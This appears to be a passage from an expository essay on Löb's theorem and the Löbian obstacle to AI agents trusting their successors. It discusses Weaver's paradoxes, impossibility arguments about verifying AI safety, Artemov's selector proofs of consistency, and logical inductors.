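Line 2 has the form □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, T proves it only for actions that T already proves will achieve the goal. Before building A0, A1 would therefore have to check every action A0 might take, which would leave little reason to build it. This difficulty is called the Löbian obstacle.

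A simple arithmetic task shows how little A1 can rule out. A0 must fill two registers with whole numbers whose sum is 8 and whose product is 12, and it writes a pair only after T proves that the pair meets both conditions. The right answer is 2 and 6. A1 would like to be sure that A0 will not write 3 and 5, whose product is 15. It cannot get this assurance by proving in T that T does not prove 3 × 5 = 12, because, as Boolos pointed out, a consistent T never proves that it fails to prove something. A1 could instead solve the problem itself, or have A0 multiply the numbers before writing them. For a goal like "the bridge will stand for a century", A0 has no such test to run before it acts.

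The obstacle disappears if A0 uses a weaker theory. If A1 reasons in ZFC and A0 in PA, A1 can prove line 2, because ZFC proves every instance of PA's soundness schema. But A0's own successor must then use a theory weaker than PA. Let T₀ be PA, let T₁ be T₀ with the soundness schema for T₀ as extra axioms, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉, which can approve one that uses T₉₈. The hundredth successor uses PA, and the series contains no weaker theory for the next one. We can extend the series upwards and number its later stages with infinite ordinals, but every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so the chain of successors still ends. Each agent also proves less than the one that built it, which defeats the purpose of self-improvement.

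Alexander reports a similar pattern for knowing machines. There can be a family of them in which each machine knows every other machine's program and knows that the machines below it in a certain ordering are truthful, as long as the ordering has no infinite descending chains. If the ordering has such a chain and the machines know some basic facts about ordinals, no such family exists.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff do not claim that this difficulty will block AI. An agent that acts only on proofs is a simplified model, and today's AI systems do not work that way. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the difficulty does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he did not show that such agents would approve of their successors (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, *Understanding Trust*, 2025).

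### Proofs that an agent cannot act on

The obstacle can also arise with a single agent. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine M that may perform some action once it has proved a sentence A in its system S.

Suppose M has an assistant that also reasons in S and reports that it has proved A. M knows that A is provable in S, but it cannot conclude A. M has to get the proof from the assistant and check it line by line, even though it knows how the check will turn out. M can have the same trouble with its own proofs. It may have a short proof that a proof of A exists, while the proof of A itself is too long for M to write down.

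An easy remedy for these two cases is to let M act on a proof of □A as well as a proof of A. M still cannot prove □A → A, but it no longer needs to. Weaver then gives two cases that this remedy does not cover.

In one of them, M proves "A or □A" without proving either half. Either half would justify the action, so the whole sentence surely should too, but M can act only on a proof of A or of □A. We also can't solve this by telling M to delete every "it is provable that" and act on what remains, because the deletion can turn a true sentence into a false one. PA proves "if PA proves that PA is consistent, then PA proves that 0 = 1". This is the second incompleteness theorem stated inside PA. Deleting "PA proves that" in both places leaves "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false if PA is consistent.

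The other case concerns general statements. Suppose that M may act once it proves that every number has a property A(n). M might prove that *for every n, S proves A(n)* and still be unable to prove that every n has the property. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked whether some system could always take this step. Weaver shows that no consistent formal system containing PA can:

1. Let A(n) be "n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in S".
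2. Take any number n. If n does not encode such a proof, a mechanical check confirms this, so S proves A(n).
3. If n does encode such a proof, then S is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n).
4. Either way, S proves A(n). This whole argument can take place inside S, so S proves that for every n, S proves A(n).
5. If S could go on to "every n has the property A(n)", it would prove its own consistency. By the second theorem, it would then be inconsistent.

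This is worse than the case of the very long proof, where M could in principle do the work and reach A. Here M will never find a proof of the general statement, because none exists in S, even though M has proved that every instance is provable.

### Two recent impossibility arguments

Two recent papers apply the same mathematics to AI systems. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all three properties in the title, strictly defined. A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if some group of people assume it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

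The proof builds a program around the AI system A, whose task is to decide whether programs halt on every input. The new program takes a program P and a record of a computation as input. It checks whether the record shows A concluding that P always halts. If not, it stops. If so, it runs P on the same input and returns a different output.

If A is accurate, the new program always halts, because it runs P only when A has correctly concluded that P halts. But A can never conclude that the new program always halts. If it did, we could feed the new program its own code and the record of A's reasoning, and it would have to return something different from what it returns. So people who assume that A is accurate can prove that the program always halts, even though A can't.

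Panigrahy and Sharan extend this to other properties, such as whether a program ever enters a "harmful" state, and to finite problems. For any time limit, some program has a short proof that it does not halt within the limit, but A needs nearly that long to determine this.

The mathematics is sound, but the people in the proof may use "A is accurate" as a premise, and A may not. If the premise is false, their argument proves nothing. A could also reach the conclusion if it had the same premise, although adding the premise would produce a new system, with a new program that it could not handle. This is Lucas's comparison again, with the assumption of reliability stated openly. The definition of human-level reasoning is also very demanding, since a single failure is enough to miss it. If an infallible mathematician's reasoning followed a program, and her colleagues assumed that she was infallible,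 she would not reason at human level either. As Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge, a system that fails on these specially built programs could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues more broadly that no algorithm can certify the safety of a truly general AI. The argument starts from Rice's theorem. Rice proved in 1953 that if a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can decide for *every* program whether it has the property. Safety is such a property, so no algorithm can sort all programs into safe and unsafe ones.

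Someone may still be able to prove a given program safe. Engineers have proved important properties of entire compilers and operating-system kernels, even though Rice's theorem covers those properties too. They did not need a method that works for every program, because they chose their program and wrote it to make a proof possible. Gumbau Mezquita partly agrees, granting that an exhaustive search can in principle settle whether any fixed, finite system is safe, though the search may be impractically long.

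The paper then proves that, for certain rules of self-modification, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next modification will leave the program's safety status unchanged. It concludes from this that we can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes, though other systems may still be safe.

That conclusion is too strong. Suppose a program is "safe" if it always halts and outputs only even numbers. Suppose also that the self-modification rule adds 4 to all of a program's outputs if its output for 0 is a multiple of 4, and adds 1 otherwise. This rule meets the conditions of the theorem, and it makes some safe programs unsafe, such as the one that always outputs 2. But if the initial program multiplies its input n by 4, its successors output 4n + 4, then 4n + 8, and so on. No two versions compute the same function, yet a few lines of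 algebra prove that every version is safe.

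## The case that the theorems leave room for self-trust

The logician Torkel Franzén argued in *Gödel's Theorem* (2005) that even if Gödel had been wrong and PA did prove Con(PA), the proof would give a doubter no reason to trust PA. As we saw, an inconsistent PA would prove Con(PA) too.

If Franzén is right, the second theorem only rules out a proof of PA's consistency within PA, which would have been worthless anyway. People trust PA because they understand its axioms as claims about numbers and find them obviously true, and because mathematicians have used these principles for a very long time without finding a contradiction. The theorem does not weaken either reason.

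However, Franzén's argument is about removing doubt, and the agent A1 in the previous section has no doubts about its theory T. A1 needs "if T proves that the action achieves the goal, then it does" as a step in a proof. Löb's theorem rules out that step, however good the reasons for trusting T are.

### Consistency as an infinite list

In *Provability of Consistency*, the logician Sergei Artemov (2026) makes the bolder claim that PA does prove its own consistency and that Con(PA) is the wrong way to express it.

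If PA is consistent, PA + ¬Con(PA) has a non-standard model, where an extra element beyond the ordinary natural numbers satisfies the formula for "encodes a proof of 0 = 1". This element does not encode a real proof, because every real proof has an ordinary natural number as its Gödel number. Artemov argues that "for every x" in Con(PA) also covers these extra elements, and that they are irrelevant to whether PA is consistent.

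Artemov therefore replaces Con(PA) with an infinite list of sentences: "0 does not encode a proof of 0 = 1", "1 does not encode a proof of 0 = 1", and so on. PA proves every sentence on the list. Artemov turns these infinitely many proofs into one finite proof, called a selector proof, which consists of a selector and a verifier. The selector is a computable procedure that takes a number n and produces a PA-proof of the sentence about n. The verifier is a single PA-proof that the selector succeeds for every n.

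*Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2024) points out that mathematicians often reason this way without remarking on it. For example, the product of two polynomials is a polynomial. PA has variables for numbers but not for polynomials, but given any two particular polynomials, a standard recipe computes the coefficients of their product, and PA proves the resulting equation. It is easy to prove that the recipe always works.

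In 2021 Moshe Vardi asked Artemov about a theory whose consistency has an especially short proof of this kind. The theory is built by adding consistency axioms to PA stage by stage, as we did with ZFC, and combining all the finite stages. Any derivation in the combined theory is finite, so it uses axioms from only finitely many stages. The next stage has an axiom stating that those axioms are consistent, so the derivation does not end in 0 = 1. This method works for every derivation, even though the combined theory does not prove its own consistency sentence.

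PA has no consistency axioms to draw on, so its selector has to do more work:

1. Take a derivation D in PA. Compute a number n such that no formula in D has complexity above n. (Complexity here is roughly the number of times a formula switches between "for every" and "there is".)
2. Arithmetic has no formula for truth in general, but for each n it has a formula Trₙ for the truth of sentences of complexity up to n. For each such sentence φ, PA proves Trₙ(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ. Write out the formula Trₙ for the n from step 1.
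3. Prove in PA that every axiom in D satisfies Trₙ, and that the rules of inference lead from formulas that satisfy Trₙ to others that do.
4. Conclude, by induction on the lines of D, that every line satisfies Trₙ.
5. Prove in PA that 0 = 1 does not satisfy Trₙ. So 0 = 1 is not a line of D.

A computer can write out these steps as a PA-proof for any given D, and PA proves that the result is always a correct proof. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) extends the method to many other theories, including ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice.

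The second theorem does not rule this out, because the selector's truth formula varies with the derivation. As n grows, the proofs need induction for more and more complex formulas, and no finite set of PA's axioms is enough for all of them. Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, shows that this is unavoidable. PA proves that each finite set of its own axioms is sound, so if one such set were enough for all the selector's proofs, PA could prove that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1, which is Con(PA).

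### What the selector proof establishes

The mathematics is correct, but whether it proves PA consistent is disputed. We normally read sentences of PA as statements about the natural numbers, and on that reading Con(PA) is true exactly when PA is consistent. Con(PA) fails in some non-standard structures, but that does not change what it means. Goodstein's theorem also fails in some of them, and nobody concludes that the sentence expressing it is about something other than Goodstein's sequences.

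Artemov's own *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency* (2025) also supports this. It proves inside PA that Con(PA) is equivalent to the statement that every sentence on the list is true. PA therefore does not prove that statement, although it does prove that every sentence on the list is provable. The missing step is from provability to truth, which was the original difficulty.

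A much simpler selector uses the two cases in Weaver's impossibility proof. If n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1, the selector writes out the mechanical check of this as a PA-proof. If n does encode one, the selector derives the required sentence from the contradiction. PA proves that this procedure always succeeds.

This selector would work just as well for an inconsistent theory. In *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, a 2019 exchange on a logicians' mailing list, Heck pointed out that the weak theory IΣ₁ proves the corresponding statement even about PA with 0 = 1 as an extra axiom. Artemov replied that this was not the notion of consistency he was proposing. Heck answered that Artemov's proof was an informal version of a proof of the same statement.

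Artemov agrees that the trivial selector does not prove consistency. In his view, a genuine proof starts with an informal argument that no derivation can contain a contradiction, and the selector must come from that argument. Distinguishing a genuine proof from the trivial selector takes informal judgement, but Artemov replies that defenders of Con(PA) also rely on such judgement when they reject Rosser-style consistency sentences.

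That is a fair reply, but its persuasive force depends on the informal argument that PA's axioms are true and its rules preserve truth. Someone who doubts induction for very complex formulas will not accept that argument, because steps 3 and 4 use such induction. For someone who already accepts PA, the selector proof shows that the argument needs no principles beyond PA's own.

Another result in Gadsby's paper makes the achievement look smaller: PA has a selector proof of the consistency of a theory W exactly when PA proves Con(PA) → Con(W). This condition is trivial when W is PA, but it cannot hold when W is PA + Con(PA), because that theory would then prove its own consistency. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire each noticed this limit in 2019, and it applies to every theory that contains PA + Con(PA). So a selector proof in PA shows that W is consistent *if PA is*. Gadsby does not take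 a side on whether PA has proved its own consistency.

Freund (2019), in *Provability of Consistency*, a post on the same mailing list, objects that Artemov's list does not give Hilbert the guarantee he wanted, which is that if PA proves that every number passes some mechanical check, then every number really does pass. Con(PA) does provide this guarantee, because if a number failed, PA would prove that it failed and so contradict itself. Artemov answers that if a particular number failed, we could write down a particular PA-proof of 0 = 1, which the selector proof rules out. This covers each particular number, but it does not give PA a proof of the general guarantee.

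### An agent that knows only that a proof exists

Artemov says the selector proof removes a supposed barrier to AI that verifies itself, and he lists "local reflection" among the principles that PA can selector-prove about itself. "Local reflection" here cannot mean the soundness schema □φ → φ. A selector proof of a list gives an ordinary proof of each item, so PA would prove □φ → φ for every φ, and by Löb's theorem it would prove every sentence.

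PA does have a weaker, explicit form of reflection. For any particular number n and sentence φ, PA proves "if n encodes a proof of φ, then φ". If n does encode a proof of φ, then PA proves φ, and the implication follows. If it does not, PA can refute the "if" part by a mechanical check, and the implication again follows. Gadsby shows that PA can also prove that it proves every sentence of this form.

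Before A1 builds A0, A1 knows only that A0 will have *some* proof that its action achieves the goal, but explicit reflection requires a particular proof. A0 could send A1 each proof before acting, but then A1 would have to check them all, like Weaver's machine with its assistant. Artemov acknowledges in *Non-Compact Proofs* (2025) that going from "a proof of φ exists" to φ still requires □φ → φ, so selector proofs do not remove the Löbian obstacle.

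### Theories that trust their successors

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described two ways around the obstacle in 2013. One uses an infinite sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, ..., all containing PA. Each theory should prove that the next one is sound. The first agent reasons in T₀, its successor in T₁, and so on.

The simplest version gives each Tₙ an axiom stating, for every sentence φ, that if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ. It fails for the following reason:

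1. Suppose PA proves that all the theories in the sequence are inconsistent. Then each Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent, because Tₙ contains PA.
2. But each Tₙ also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. So each Tₙ is inconsistent.
3. PA can carry out this reasoning. It therefore proves "if PA proves that all the theories are inconsistent, then they are".
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that all the theories are inconsistent. PA is sound, so they are.

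The repair adds a condition to the trust axioms, so that Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁ only if n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in ZF. Assume that ZF is consistent. For each particular n, PA proves the condition by a mechanical check, so Tₙ does trust Tₙ₊₁. But PA cannot prove that it can do this for *every* n, so it can no longer carry out step 2. By Gadsby's result, such a proof would require PA to prove Con(PA) → Con(ZF). ZF proves Con(PA), so ZF would then prove its own consistency.

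The choice of ZF matters because conditions about proofs in PA would be exactly the sentences on Artemov's list. PA has a selector proof of those sentences, so the argument would apply again and all the theories would be inconsistent.

The repaired theories are consistent, but T₀ proves that ZF is inconsistent. If we add Con(ZF) to every theory in the sequence, all the conditions follow from one axiom, so PA can prove in general that each enlarged theory proves the next one consistent. By the argument above, the enlarged theories are all inconsistent. Since T₀ is inconsistent with Con(ZF), it proves ¬Con(ZF). An agent that reasoned in T₀ would expect a long enough search through ZF's proofs to turn up a contradiction, which is a strange belief for a trustworthy agent.

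Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also claimed that this construction achieves reflectively coherent belief, meaning that an agent can always infer "A(n) is true for every n" from "for every n, I can prove A(n)". Weaver's impossibility proof contradicts this claim. T₀ can make the inference for proofs in T₁, but not for its own proofs.

The second construction uses the same theory for every agent. It adds a symbol κ to the language for a natural number that the theory does not specify. Under the new axioms, if κ is greater than 0 and the theory proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true. So if a successor proves that its plan is safe for κ steps, its parent can conclude that the plan is safe for κ − 1 steps, provided that κ is greater than 0.

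We can check from outside that the axioms are consistent. If κ is 0, they are trivially true. Suppose they are true when κ is n. Then everything the theory proves is also true when κ is n, which is what the axioms require when κ is n + 1. By induction, the axioms are true for every value of κ, so the trust can last for as many steps as we like.

The agent never proves that κ is greater than 0. If it did, it would prove its own consistency. All its conclusions about its successors depend on this unproved condition, and it is unclear what κ would mean to a real agent. Both constructions show that Löb's theorem allows more than the simplest version of the obstacle suggests, but neither gives an agent a sensible set of beliefs.

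James Payor found a different approach in 2025. In a simple setting, an agent A1 can approve a successor A0 by proving that safety proofs for A0's actions will exist later, instead of proving that the actions will be safe. A1 can often prove this by reading A0's program, because A0 acts only when it has a safety proof. A1 never has to conclude that the actions are safe, though we can conclude this ourselves if we trust the theory.

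A careless version of this idea would approve every action. Suppose we call an action "acceptable" if it is safe or if the theory proves that it is acceptable. From this definition, the theory proves "if this action is provably acceptable, it is acceptable" for every action. By Löb's theorem, the theory then proves that every action is acceptable, including dangerous ones.

Other proposals change the agent's logic. Weaver adds a predicate for "assertible" to arithmetic, with rules that do not assume that every sentence is either assertible or not. The resulting system can affirm its own soundness in terms of assertibility. Ahrenbach offers two weaker logics of belief that avoid the contradiction in the standard ones. The finiteness of real agents does not remove the problem alone, because Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem in 2016 for agents that search only for proofs up to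 a certain length.

### Trust as a matter of probability

An agent that assigns probabilities does not need to be certain that its reasoning is sound. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described logical inductors, computable procedures that assign probabilities to mathematical sentences and revise them over time. We can think of a sentence's probability as the price of a share that pays 1 if the sentence is true. A procedure is a logical inductor if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount.

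Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors trust their future selves. An inductor's current probability for φ, conditional on its assigning φ a probability above 90% on some later day, is approximately 90% or more. If it kept assigning much lower conditional probabilities, a trader could make money by buying shares that would be worth more later.

This self-trust property resembles the soundness schema, with "I will be confident of φ" in place of "φ is provable". It avoids Löb's theorem because it holds only approximately. The error shrinks to zero over time, but the result gives no rate, so it guarantees nothing about any particular day. It also doesn't cover how an agent should choose its actions or design a successor.

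For any computable bound that grows with time, such as 2ⁿ symbols on day n, a logical inductor based on PA becomes almost certain that PA has no proof of 0 = 1 within that bound. But if PA is sound, the inductor's probability for Con(PA), the statement that PA is consistent, settles at a value strictly between 0 and 1.

The value cannot be 0. If the price of Con(PA) kept falling towards 0, a trader could buy one share when it fell below 1/2, another below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on. The trader would spend less than 1 in total and own more and more shares. PA never refutes Con(PA), so each share might still pay 1. This counts as unlimited profit at limited risk, which the defining condition of a logical inductor forbids. The value cannot be 1 either, since PA never proves Con(PA) and a trader could buy shares in ¬Con(PA) in the same way.
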